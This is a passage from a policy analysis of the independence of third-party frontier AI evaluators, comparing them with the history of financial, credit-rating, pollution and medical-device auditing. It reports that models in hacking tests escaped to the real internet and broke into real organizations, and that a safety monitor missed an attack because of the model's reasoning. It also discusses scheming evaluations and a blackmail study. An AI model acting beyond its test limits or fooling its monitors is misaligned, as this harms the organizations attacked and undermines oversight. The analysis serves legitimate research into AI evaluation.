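SecureBio may also have to withhold what it knows about OpenAI from the Commission. The consortium's job includes briefing the Commission on new models and incidents, and the Commission would want to know about findings like the gap SecureBio found in the refusals of an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra. But OpenAI's sample contracts require written approval before an evaluator publishes results from an unreleased model. If SecureBio worked under similar terms, it would have had to leave the gap out of any briefing until OpenAI agreed to disclose it.

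SecureBio could also use the information without revealing it. An adviser who knows about a weakness can suggest that the AI Office test for it and give some other reason. That might be good for public safety, but it would break the spirit of the promise to OpenAI. An adviser determined to keep that promise might instead avoid the subject, and the Commission would get worse advice than it would from someone who didn't know about the weakness.

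The risk is smaller because FAR.AI leads the consortium, other members can challenge SecureBio's work, and the AI Office helps set the thresholds. But some of the other members have also received developers' money. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry group, lists FAR.AI, SecureBio and their subcontractor Nemesys Insights in its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. It also lists Apollo, Faculty and FutureHouse, which have all worked for UK AISI. These grants pay for research, not for testing any particular model, so the conflict is milder than with a fee from OpenAI.

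In its first year, Apollo similarly built deception tests for UK AISI while advising a developer it didn't name on the part of the developer's safety policy that dealt with deceptive models. If UK AISI later used the tests on that developer's model, Apollo would have influenced both the company's promises and how the government checked them.

### Walls and recusals

METR has the clearest separation on record. Its six employees embedded at Anthropic work apart from their colleagues, who can't see what the six learn there. As long as none of the six also advises the AI Office, Anthropic's secrets should stay out of METR's advice to it. But the separation is meant to protect Anthropic's information, and METR can still judge Anthropic's risks with the same methods it recommends to Anthropic's regulator. METR promises to disclose in its assessments any conflict it couldn't remove, which could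 include this one.

SecureBio's and FAR.AI's announcements don't mention separate teams or recusals for the European work. The Commission may have required them in the contract, since they would help keep its tests private.

Britain hired Faculty for the survey of safeguards under DSIT's *DPS Schedule 6 (Order Form Template and Order Schedules)* (2024), which lists "None" under special terms. The form therefore adds no special restriction on working for the companies whose systems Faculty was studying, but the order also includes the government's standard terms, which may contain a general duty to avoid conflicts.

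Faculty finished that survey in March 2025. In September 2026, Anthropic chose Faculty to test its safeguards. UK AISI's notice doesn't name the systems in the survey, but if Claude was one of them, Faculty had already studied Claude's safeguards for a government that tests Anthropic's models. Anthropic would benefit from that experience, but UK AISI would want to be sure that Faculty didn't also bring what it had learned about the government's methods.

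British officials have since started to record that they check for conflicts of interest. In a Find a Tender notice for a £10.5 million Centre for AI Measurement, due to run from April 2026 to March 2030, they entered "Yes" for having prepared a conflicts assessment but did not describe the conflicts they considered.

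## What happens when several developers and governments rely on one evaluator?

Suppose three governments each check a new model for the same dangerous fault, and each check has a 20% chance of missing it. If the checks are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. If all three rely on one evaluator's result, that chance rises to 20%, which is 25 times as high. If they share one result half the time and check separately the other half, the chance is halfway between, at 10.4%. These numbers are invented, but even occasional sharing would remove much of the benefit of having three governments check.

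Separate reports from two evaluators may not be independent checks, because both evaluators can use the same test software, statistics or assumptions about how models behave. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* found in 75 system cards that a few outside evaluators keep reappearing across developers, which makes such overlap likely.

### One test environment, four developers

In 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google all reached the real internet during Irregular's simulated hacking tests and broke into the systems of real organizations.

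Anthropic's case is the best documented. The company's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) names Irregular as the partner in all three incidents. Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration left the connection open.

In one test, Irregular's fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another test, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company, then stopped when it concluded the company was real.

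The other developers described similar faults. OpenAI (2026) reported that its model had exploited a real website whose name matched Irregular's fictional target. CTV News reported that Meta also blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reported that Gemini entered the companies' systems in May, once by guessing a password and twice with login details it found in public records.

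Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the problem to a single test scenario. But Anthropic described a different fictional scenario for each of its three incidents. If Anthropic is right, the problem affected more scenarios than Irregular suggested. The Record noted that Irregular did not say how many incidents occurred in total.

The main victims were the organizations that the models broke into. Neither Irregular nor the two victims that Anthropic first managed to reach had noticed anything. Anthropic started looking on July 23, after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, and by the next day had found all three incidents, some of which dated from April. Irregular's customers could have run such a search months earlier, but apparently none had. A developer can easily assume that someone else has already checked a supplier that all its rivals use.

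A casual check by Irregular would probably have found nothing. According to Irregular, models strayed in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually only after hundreds of steps. The logs of a hacking test are also full of suspicious activity by design. Anthropic's three incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs it reviewed, so someone who read 1,000 of those runs at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing one. Irregular typically had 48 to 72 hours to complete an evaluation, which left little time for reading logs.

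Hiring a second company to run hacking tests wouldn't have protected the victims, because the harm came from running the test rather than from a wrong score. A second round of testing might have created another risky environment. UK AISI had its own incident that July, in a test where it had deliberately turned on internet access. It recorded 19 events in which models went beyond the test's limits, two of them involving GPT-5.6 Sol. But UK AISI's monitoring detected the activity three days after the test began, and its staff contained it within about an hour.

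A second organization checking Irregular's work would have been more useful. Anthropic's first search missed a set of transcripts from tests with internet access. Anthropic found them in August while gathering material for METR, which had agreed to investigate. They included a fourth incident, from January, involving the same testing partner.

Using the same tester may also have helped the developers learn of the problem sooner than if four separate companies had run the tests. Anthropic told Irregular about the problem on July 27, and Irregular notified OpenAI two days later. Irregular then cut off internet access for every model it tests, according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026).

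Nothing public connects the fault to the hacking tests that Irregular had earlier designed for UK AISI.

### One measure of progress

Developers, UK AISI and forecasters all use METR's time horizon to track how fast AI is improving, so a mistake in it affects all of them. On March 3, 2026, METR corrected a mistake, which lowered the 50% time horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

METR (2026) assumes that a model's chance of success on a task is 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β), where *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the model's 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half, whatever the value of β.

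By the same formula, a model succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of length *h* × (1/4)^(1/β). If a model's 50% horizon is 12 hours, its 80% horizon is 3 hours when β is 1 and about 1.2 hours when β is 0.6.

METR fits *h* and β to a model's test results. Until March, its software also penalized large values of β, which made every curve a little too shallow. For the strongest models, this pushed the 50% point toward longer tasks, as METR had no tasks longer than 30 hours to constrain the far end of the curve. The mistake also made the weakest models look worse than they were.

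The practical harm was probably small. One of the measure's main creators wrote for METR (2026) in January that horizons had grown about sixfold in nine months, which means they doubled roughly every three and a half months. At that pace, a 20% reduction equals about five weeks of progress. There is no sign that any developer released or held back a model because of it.

Other uncertainties are larger. When METR left out the tasks available online, Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell from about 12 hours to just over 7. METR (2026) timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the lengths of the rest. Errors in task lengths might account for about 30% of the best models' horizons, though METR couldn't rule out anything from zero to 60%.

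Better results can lower a model's estimated horizon. If METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task under 15 minutes, its estimate would drop from 12 hours to 9, because the curve would become steeper. A forecaster who quotes "12 hours" without this background claims much more precision than METR does.

METR corrected the penalty itself and published an explanation, but did not say who first noticed the mistake. It publishes its analysis code and raw data, so an outside statistician could have found the error without testing any models. A second evaluator with its own long tasks would help more with the bigger uncertainties, because reanalyzing METR's roughly 230 tasks can't establish whether they represent other kinds of work.

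Developers and governments that rely on METR's time-horizon measure also lose it at the same time. METR has warned since May 2026, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. It has too few staff to measure every important model, and lists Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3 among those without a time-horizon figure.

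### Shared staff and assumptions

Evaluators can also make the same mistakes because they learned the work in the same places. Beth Barnes worked at OpenAI before she started METR, and Ryan Greenblatt moved to METR from Redwood. Sören Mindermann was scientific lead of the first International AI Safety Report, a survey for governments, and co-wrote an Anthropic study in which models resorted to blackmail, according to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*.

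These examples don't show how common such moves are, and nobody seems to have counted them. Kalkar and colleagues describe the pool of qualified evaluators as small and heavily overlapping with developers' staff. They also cite Bogen, O'Shaughnessy and Gueorguieva (2026), who make the stronger claim that many evaluators and developers' employees know each other socially and think about AI risk in similar ways. This could create a "monoculture" that weakens scrutiny. If so, three honest evaluators working separately could all overlook the same fault, and the 0.8% in the opening example would be far too low.

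The harm from a monoculture is hard to document because people don't tend to notice an assumption that everyone shares. The closest evidence is a report that UK AISI published in July 2025 on tests for scheming. UK AISI found that many of these tests relied on anecdotes, lacked hypotheses and control conditions, and led researchers to exaggerate their results. It compared them to studies in the 1970s in which researchers excited about talking to apes misinterpreted chimpanzees' use of signs. The review benefited from having cognitive and social scientists on the team, who usually have more training in designing experiments than machine learning researchers do.

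But the report only weakly supports the monoculture claim. UK AISI is part of the small circle, having hired Apollo to build deception tests, and it still criticized the field openly. It also praised some of the work, including the control condition in a paper led by Greenblatt. A separate review of 445 AI evaluations in many areas found similar problems, such as undefined concepts and claims that went beyond the evidence. Weak methods seem common in AI research generally, so a shared social circle may contribute little to the problem.

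Trust in a model's written reasoning is a more recent example of a shared assumption. METR, Apollo, UK AISI and the developers all read the chain of thought for signs of misbehavior. Claude had repeatedly written that the systems it was attacking were simulated, and in July Anthropic concluded that it had attacked real systems because it believed this. Anthropic later reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the internet was real, but the model's behavior barely changed until the evidence was unambiguous.

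Anthropic then acknowledged that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's own statements. It now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning and recklessness. Anthropic also found that one of its new monitoring systems would have missed the Mythos 5 attack, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as a simulation. A second evaluator reading the same transcript might well have taken the model's reasoning at face value too. Anthropic exposed the mistake by rerunning the incident under changed conditions.

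### One target for hackers

An evaluator that works for several developers may hold confidential information from all of them, which makes it an attractive target. METR (2026) described its two security incidents in detail on August 31.

In March, a METR researcher was running AI agents on a personal cloud server, through an app that AI had largely written. A flaw in the app silently disabled the login check. An attacker found the server, asked an agent for the key to METR's account with a model developer, and got it. The key worked only for public models, but the attacker used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks.

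METR didn't notice sooner because it was accustomed to heavy use and strange error messages. It also received the credits for free, so it had no bill that might have alerted it and no spending limit on the key. In February, METR had described strict controls, including a list of the only applications allowed on its computers, but the researcher's personal server was outside METR's infrastructure.

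In May, someone warned METR that hackers were targeting it, apparently for money and perhaps to get access to the most advanced models. METR shut down nearly all its public services while it investigated. One service had a bug that exposed unpublished test data, including data from sensitive models that had been uploaded there by accident. METR restored the service a few days later without noticing the bug, which an independent security researcher then found and reported for a reward. The hackers had probed the same service, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the bug or obtained any private data.

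The known damage was therefore limited to the stolen credits. METR worked out the first incident on its own after three weeks, but needed help from outsiders with both the hackers and the bug in May.

Adding a second evaluator wouldn't have prevented either incident, and it would give hackers another target. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each evaluator has a 5% chance of a serious break-in each year. If one evaluator holds the secrets of four developers, all four have a 5% chance of losing them together. If four evaluators hold one developer's secrets each, the chance of at least one leak rises to about 18.5%, but a leak of all four becomes extremely unlikely. On average, 0.2 developers a year lose their secrets under either arrangement. If every developer gave its secrets to two evaluators to get a second opinion, the average number of leaks would double.

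Outside security testing is a more direct remedy. METR has hired a security lead and bought more help from its consultant, Calif, including simulated attacks.

### The case for relying on a few evaluators

METR's time horizon estimates were slightly wrong before March. But because METR had tested different developers' models on the same tasks and fitted their results in the same way, people could still compare the models, and one correction fixed the whole series. Such comparisons are harder elsewhere because, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), outside assessments vary widely in scope, access and rigor.

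Assessing one developer also teaches evaluators how to assess the next. Charnock and colleagues describe METR's work inside a developer in March 2026 as the first embedded assessment of its kind. By the time METR and Redwood attacked OpenAI's monitoring that summer, METR had spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's. A new evaluator would have had to learn during the assessment, using up the developer's time and its own limited access.

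One good evaluator can also catch more faults than several poor ones. If a skilled evaluator misses a fault 5% of the time and three unskilled ones each miss it 40% of the time, all three unskilled evaluators miss it 6.4% of the time, even if their checks are independent.

A bigger problem arises if the developer can choose which result to publish. In the opening example, there was only a 0.8% chance that all three independent evaluators would miss the fault, but a 48.8% chance that at least one would. A developer that hired all three and published only the most favorable report could therefore show the public a clean result almost half the time.

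This is a strong argument against letting developers shop around for an evaluator, but a weaker one against having more evaluators, because publishing every result would remove the advantage of shopping around. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* recommends accreditation and clear guidelines so that a more diverse field can still do good work. Without such measures, a few skilled evaluators are probably safer than many weak ones.

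### Error or capture?

More evaluators can help catch errors caused by faulty methods or tools if they don't all use the same faulty tool. An evaluator can also be captured, meaning that it comes to serve the interests of the developers it is supposed to judge. More evaluators help much less against capture if they all need the same developers' permission to work.

The documented failures look like errors rather than capture. Irregular's open internet connection embarrassed four of its customers, which no captured evaluator would have wanted. METR's curve-fitting mistake came from its software and affected every developer's models. The stolen key cost a developer credits and embarrassed METR. The monoculture claim comes closest to capture, because evaluators could absorb developers' views without any payment or threat, but Kalkar and colleagues present it as a risk, not as something that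 has already distorted a finding.

Irregular's handling of the aftermath shows milder signs of deference. It wrote that its main incident revealed nothing particularly notable about the behavior of any specific model, which suited its customers. Anthropic later reached a harsher conclusion about its own models. In a simulation of a similar situation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer Claude models behaved similarly about 30% of the time. Irregular may simply have written before anyone had run those tests.

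Irregular also waited to publish its account until what it called "all relevant customers" had commented. It had told the affected developers about the problem in late July. According to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*, Google notified the authorities but saw no need for a public announcement because Gemini had stopped itself in each case. Google confirmed the break-ins on September 18, after the Wall Street Journal reported them. Irregular may have owed its customers confidentiality, but for about six weeks after Meta's disclosure, the public knew of only three of the four affected developers that Irregular knew about.

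## What does the history of auditing show about independence?

In many industries, companies choose and pay their own outside auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues wrote in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) that in every market they knew of, the audited company hired its auditor directly.

Financial auditing, credit ratings, medical device certification and pollution auditing in the Indian state of Gujarat have all had serious failures. The evidence from Gujarat is the best because researchers ran an experiment there. The other three cases are famous because of their failures, so they show how independence can fail but not how often it does.

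### Enron and Arthur Andersen

Enron, an American energy company, collapsed in December 2001 after hiding debts and inflating its profits. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved its accounts. In 2000, Andersen earned about $25 million from Enron for auditing and about $27 million for consulting and other work. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) write in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that Andersen ignored signs of fraud because it didn't want to upset a valuable client.

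The consulting work gave Enron a quiet way to put pressure on its auditor. A listed company that fires its auditor has to tell investors, who may wonder why, but it can move a consulting contract to another firm without attracting much attention.

Some people at Andersen expected trouble with Enron. In February 2001, senior partners discussed whether to keep it as a client, noted that its fees could reach $100 million a year, and kept it. Soon afterward, Andersen took Carl Bass, an in-house accounting expert, off Enron matters after Enron complained about him. Bass had objected to some of Enron's methods.

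The $52 million Enron paid Andersen was only about 0.6% of the firm's worldwide revenue of roughly $9 billion, so Andersen could easily have survived losing the account. The partners who ran it had much more to lose. An evaluator with many funders and clients could have the same problem if one team's work depends on a single developer.

Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which banned auditors from selling many other services, such as bookkeeping and financial system design, to companies they audit. A committee of the company's board, rather than the managers whose accounts the auditor checks, must now hire the auditor and approve its fees. The lead audit partner must hand the client over to another partner after five years. The act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which registers audit firms, inspects their work and can fine or bar them.

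Under these rules, the company still pays its auditor. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, had wanted companies to change audit firms regularly, not just audit partners. Duflo and colleagues point out that Congress did not adopt this idea. It is hard to tell how much each rule helped, because Congress introduced them together and left no similar group of listed companies under the old system to compare with.

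Among AI evaluators, Faculty has the conflict closest to Andersen's, because its owner, Accenture, is also Anthropic's business partner. American rules bar an auditor from most direct business relationships with a company it audits, so Faculty would probably not qualify as Anthropic's independent auditor if the same rules applied. (Accenture began as Andersen's consulting arm, but it broke away in 2000 and had no part in the Enron audit.)

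### From five big audit firms to four

Andersen's staff had destroyed Enron documents, and a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in June 2002. Andersen stopped auditing public companies that August. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then the firm had lost its clients and nearly all its employees.

That left Deloitte, Ernst & Young, KPMG and PricewaterhouseCoopers to audit almost all of the largest American companies. A big company often has fewer than four to choose from. If it buys consulting from two of them, the Sarbanes-Oxley rules may bar both from auditing it.

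In 2005, KPMG admitted to selling fraudulent tax shelters. The Justice Department charged the firm but agreed to drop the case if KPMG paid $456 million and changed its practices. The attorney general, Alberto Gonzales, said that convicting an organization can hurt innocent workers and others. Prosecutors might have settled anyway, but they knew that Andersen had collapsed after its conviction and that losing KPMG would leave only three large audit firms.

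A similar problem could arise with AI evaluators. If SecureBio made a serious mistake, a developer or government that stopped using it would struggle to find another organization with comparable biology tests and experience with unreleased models. No public body can suspend an AI evaluator.

But replacing an AI evaluator should take less time than replacing a giant audit firm. Auditing a multinational company takes hundreds of people in many countries, while METR's team at Anthropic has six people. A new evaluator could become useful quickly if developers gave it access.

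Concentration could also make auditors more honest, since a firm with a valuable reputation has more to lose from a scandal. Duflo and colleagues accept this argument but think recent American history counts against relying on it. They conclude that even a very concentrated market doesn't keep reports reliable without a regulator watching.

### Credit ratings before the 2008 crisis

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Until about 1970, investors paid for the ratings. The main agencies then began to charge the companies and banks that issue the debt.

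This let issuers shop for ratings. A bank selling a package of mortgages could ask several agencies for a preliminary opinion, then hire and pay the one with the most favorable answer. An agency that was too strict lost the fee. Ratings shopping can mislead investors even if every agency is honest, because the issuer will tend to pick the agency that has overrated the package the most.

Many ratings turned out to be far too high. The commission that Congress set up to investigate the crisis found that Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006. Bias was one cause, but the agencies had also underestimated how far house prices could fall across the country at once, a mistake that an agency paid by investors could have made too.

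Duflo and colleagues cite two studies that help separate bias from error. Griffin and Tang compared two teams inside one credit rating agency that judged the same kind of complex debt. The team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the team closer to the business of selling them, and the gap between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared a rating agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

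In 2008, New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, got the credit rating agencies to agree to charge upfront for their work. An agency would then be paid even if the issuer didn't like its opinion, but it would still want to be hired again, as a paid AI evaluator does.

Regulators made the damage from bad ratings worse by writing ratings into their rules. In 1975, the SEC began using ratings from recognized agencies to decide how much capital brokers had to hold. Later rules let banks hold less capital against highly rated debt, and many funds could buy only debt with a high rating. Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch issued nearly all the ratings, so one shared mistake could weaken the safeguards of many institutions at once. In 2010, Congress ordered federal regulators to remove ratings from their rules.

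Governments don't yet rely on AI evaluators in this way, and no law lets a company release a model because METR or Apollo has approved it. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes requiring developers of the most advanced models to engage at least one qualified independent evaluator. That would guarantee evaluators some work, as the SEC's rule did for the rating agencies. The danger would be greater if a favorable verdict also earned a developer lighter regulation and the developer could still choose the evaluator.

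Bias would be harder to detect in AI evaluation than in credit ratings. Thousands of bonds either default or don't, so researchers can eventually measure how accurate the ratings were. An evaluator that calls the risk of a catastrophe "very low" may look right for years even if it was wrong.

### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996, Gujarat's High Court introduced yearly pollution audits for industrial plants likely to pollute heavily. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollution in the plant's wastewater and boiler smoke, and sent a report to the plant and the state pollution board.

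The system had strict rules. The board recertified audit teams every two years, and no team could audit more than 15 plants a year. An audit firm could check the same plant for at most three years in a row, and it could lose its certification for a false report.

But a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees, and plants reported paying only about 24,000 (roughly $480) for an audit. At that price, many auditors probably didn't take all the measurements. The board assumed the reports were inaccurate and barely looked at them.

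In 2009 and 2010, Duflo and colleagues worked with the board to test a different system at 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly assigned 233 plants to the new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- **Assignment.** The researchers chose each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- **Payment.** Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
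- **Re-checks.** Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew about the re-checks but not when they would happen.
- **Accuracy pay.** In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The average stayed at 45,000.

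Late in the second year, the colleges also made unannounced checks at some of the plants under the old system. This let the researchers compare the auditors' reports with independent measurements in both groups.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for airborne particles, with 73% in a narrow band just below it. Independent measurements showed that 59% exceeded the limit. The independent readings also didn't cluster just below the limit, as they would have if plants had been meeting it as cheaply as possible.

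| Outcome | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |
| Particle readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particle readings just below the limit, according to re-checks | 19% | 14% |
| Average error in reported pollution | 0.30 standard deviations too low | 0.09 too low |

The standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary. The new system removed about 70% of the underreporting, but auditors still reported many more particle readings just below the limit than the re-checks found.

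Nine firms worked under both systems at the same time in the first year, and 15 did in the second. These firms were about 18 percentage points less likely to report that a reading met the limit under the new system, so the improvement didn't come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

The plants also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, the researchers surveyed 408 plants. Among those outside a parallel experiment on inspections, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. The size of this effect is uncertain because it depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old system. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the reduction fell to between 0.11 and 0.14.

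Nearly all the reduction was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could be chance. The board's penalties probably explain this pattern, because accurate reports exposed the worst polluters to the harshest penalties. The board threatened closure or ordered a power cut in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than 1.5 times the limit.

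The researchers tested the four parts as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one helped. There is some weaker evidence about paying auditors for accuracy, because reported pollution rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when that pay began. They roughly estimated that the new system cost $1,300 per plant and produced $7,300 in benefits. They also warned that two years might be too short to show long-term effects, since the colleges could eventually collude with the auditors.

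Re-checks would suit many AI tests. A second team could repeat a random fifth of an evaluator's tests on the same model version with the same settings, and compare the scores. It couldn't re-check METR's overall judgment of a developer's risk this way, because no instrument measures that risk.

AI regulators would also need something like the board's penalties, because an accurate report might not change much at a developer if neither the developer's customers nor the government acted on it.

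### PIP and TÜV Rheinland

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled many of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical silicone it had declared. TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company, had certified PIP's quality system in 1997, which helped PIP sell its implants across Europe. PIP chose and paid TÜV Rheinland, but the certificates had legal force throughout the European Union because the German authorities had designated TÜV Rheinland a "notified body".

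TÜV Rheinland made eight visits to PIP between 1998 and 2008 and announced each one in advance. It did not examine the company's business records or test the implants, and PIP's staff hid the industrial silicone before inspectors arrived. French health inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, after doctors had reported an unusual number of ruptured implants. By then, about 300,000 women worldwide had received PIP implants. In 2013, a French court sentenced PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, to four years in prison.

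TÜV Rheinland said that PIP had deceived it too. The audits were weak mostly because they checked so little, though payment by the manufacturer may have contributed. Manufacturers could choose among dozens of notified bodies, and one that insisted on surprise visits might have lost customers to a less strict competitor.

Koivula and Tlaie suggest an older part of TÜV's history as a model for AI. In 1865, a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery and killed one person. More than 20 business owners then founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. This association grew into the first TÜV. An inspector that also insures a boiler has a strong financial reason to find its faults. TÜV Rheinland did not insure PIP's implants, so it lacked that incentive.

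AI evaluators often depend on records that the developer supplies, as METR did when it investigated the Hugging Face attack. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four levels of assurance. An auditor could rule out significant deception by the developer only at the highest level, which is not yet technically possible.

AI evaluators also have a problem that TÜV Rheinland didn't. When a model recognizes a test, the effect is similar to an announced visit, even if the developer has been honest.

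The PIP case also shows how government approval can make a limited check seem more authoritative than it is. SecureBio's European contract doesn't give official status to its reports for OpenAI, but a developer could easily suggest otherwise to customers by mentioning the contract next to a good result.

### Fees, standards and legal duties

In all four cases, the company being examined paid for the work. Lessons about payment therefore apply more directly to Apollo and Faculty than to METR. METR takes no fees, but its need for access can have much the same effect as payment.

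In one respect, an AI evaluator is in a weaker position than a financial auditor. A listed company has to publish audited accounts, so if it fires its auditor, it must hire another and give the new one access to its books. A developer in the United States can dismiss an evaluator without replacing it.

SE Gyges argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR's personal ties would also disqualify it under the rules for accountants. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. It works from Constellation, a research center that also hosts some of those companies' employees. An accountant who had dated or lived with someone they were auditing would generally have a conflict of interest.

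Gyges is right that METR is less separate from developers than an audit firm has to be from its clients. But Andersen's main problem was the money it stood to lose, not its staff's friendships. Applying accountants' independence rules to all of METR would also exclude many of the few people who can do this work. METR could keep individual employees off assessments of companies where they have close friends or partners, as Apollo does for staff with financial interests.

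AI evaluators also have fewer agreed standards. Accounting rules specify, often in detail, how a company should record a debt or a sale, so investigators could compare Enron's accounts with those rules and show where Andersen had gone wrong. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes the standards for cooperation between developers and outside assessors as "nascent", and says developers usually grant access through custom contracts that the public rarely sees. If an evaluator is too lenient about the risk of losing control of a model, critics may have no clear rule to cite.

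General scientific standards fill part of the gap. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* rejected Anthropic's employee survey as strong evidence about risk because of its sample size, its wording and the breadth of its questions. Statisticians could judge those objections without AI-specific rules. Anthropic gave METR much deeper access five months later despite the criticism. That is a point against treating METR as another Andersen, though Anthropic had by then publicly committed to outside scrutiny.

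The legal duties of AI evaluators are unsettled too. Investors can sue an auditor, but they often have to prove more than a simple mistake. After the PIP scandal, women with the implants sued TÜV Rheinland in Germany and France. In 2017, the EU's highest court ruled that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records, but had to act if it saw evidence of a problem. In 2021, a Paris appeal court found that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent. By then, EU law required notified bodies to make surprise audits at least once every five years.

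Nobody has settled what an AI evaluator owes to people harmed by a model it judged safe. METR tells readers not to treat some of its work as formal oversight, which is honest but leaves them without the protection of a legal duty. Strict liability could make evaluators more careful, but it could also drive small nonprofits out of the field, because one successful claim might cost more than they own.

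### Are embedded evaluators like bank examiners?

Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the officials who work inside large banks. In a passage that Gyges quotes, Amodei called banking a precedent because regulators sometimes place "supervisors" alongside a bank's employees. Anthropic repeated the comparison when METR's team arrived in October, according to Clubic and Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Clubic reported that regulators station examiners inside large banks to spot dangers early, because a large bank knows its own risks better than any outsider.

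The comparison works well as an explanation of why evaluators need to be on site, but Anthropic itself acknowledged that the parallel isn't perfect, according to Clubic. The differences are large:

| | Resident examiners at large US banks | METR's team at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who selects them | The regulator | Anthropic and METR, by agreement |
| Basis of access | Law | A voluntary agreement |
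| What they can do about a problem | Their agency can order changes, fine the bank or remove managers | Report it to Anthropic and the public |
| Publication | Findings are mostly confidential | METR publishes, with limited redactions |

Gyges concludes that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. That is correct, and the October agreement didn't change it. No law forces Anthropic to keep the team or follow its advice. Banks, by contrast, have to let examiners in and obey orders from the examiners' agencies.

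METR may still be some check. The public rarely learns what a resident bank examiner has found, but METR can warn customers, investors and governments directly, which matters most if one of them is willing to act. Krell, the security specialist who thought six people too few, adds that banks have rotating examiners and decades of experience with the process, according to Global Security Mag.

Bank supervision also shows that legal powers don't guarantee independence. Before the 2008 crisis, an American lender could change its regulator by changing its charter. Countrywide, a giant mortgage lender, did this in 2007 and came under the Office of Thrift Supervision, which was funded mainly by fees from the lenders it supervised. Washington Mutual, which provided 12% to 15% of that office's revenue, failed in 2008, and Congress later abolished the office.

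Examiners can also become too close to the banks they work in. In 2009, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to review how it had supervised banks before the financial crisis. He found that its staff had deferred too much to the banks and that some were afraid to speak up. METR's team faces the same social pressure with less authority to resist it, since the bank examiners had legal powers and didn't depend on an invitation.

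### Which lessons carry over?

The ban on side business applies to AI evaluators almost unchanged, because an evaluator that earns more from a developer's other contracts than from the evaluation has a conflict of interest in any industry. Surprise checks also apply, but for AI they mean testing a model with tests it doesn't detect and examining records the developer did not select.

Central payment would probably change Apollo's incentives more than METR's. For METR, the most relevant part of the Gujarat experiment is random assignment, because it stopped plants from replacing an auditor they disliked. But the Gujarat sample had 42 audit firms working in the first year, and most could do roughly the same job. AI has only a few evaluators with the right skills for each type of risk, so random assignment might send a biology team to investigate deception.

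Regular rotation would not suit AI evaluators for now. Koivula and Tlaie want evaluators that work with a single developer to rotate after a set period, as auditors of listed companies in Britain do. But an embedded team needs time to learn a developer's systems, and would take much of that knowledge with it when it left. Duflo and colleagues make the same point about auditors who have to learn a client's books, and suggest assignments longer than a year in such cases. Before the experiment, Gujarat already made plants change audit firms every three years, but the plants could choose each new auditor, and the reports were still badly wrong.

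## Which reforms would make evaluators more independent?

There are too few evaluators, and they depend on developers for access and sometimes for money. A good reform should ease at least one of these problems without making the others much worse. For example, banning fees from developers would remove a conflict of interest but could put a small evaluator out of business.

### A common fund

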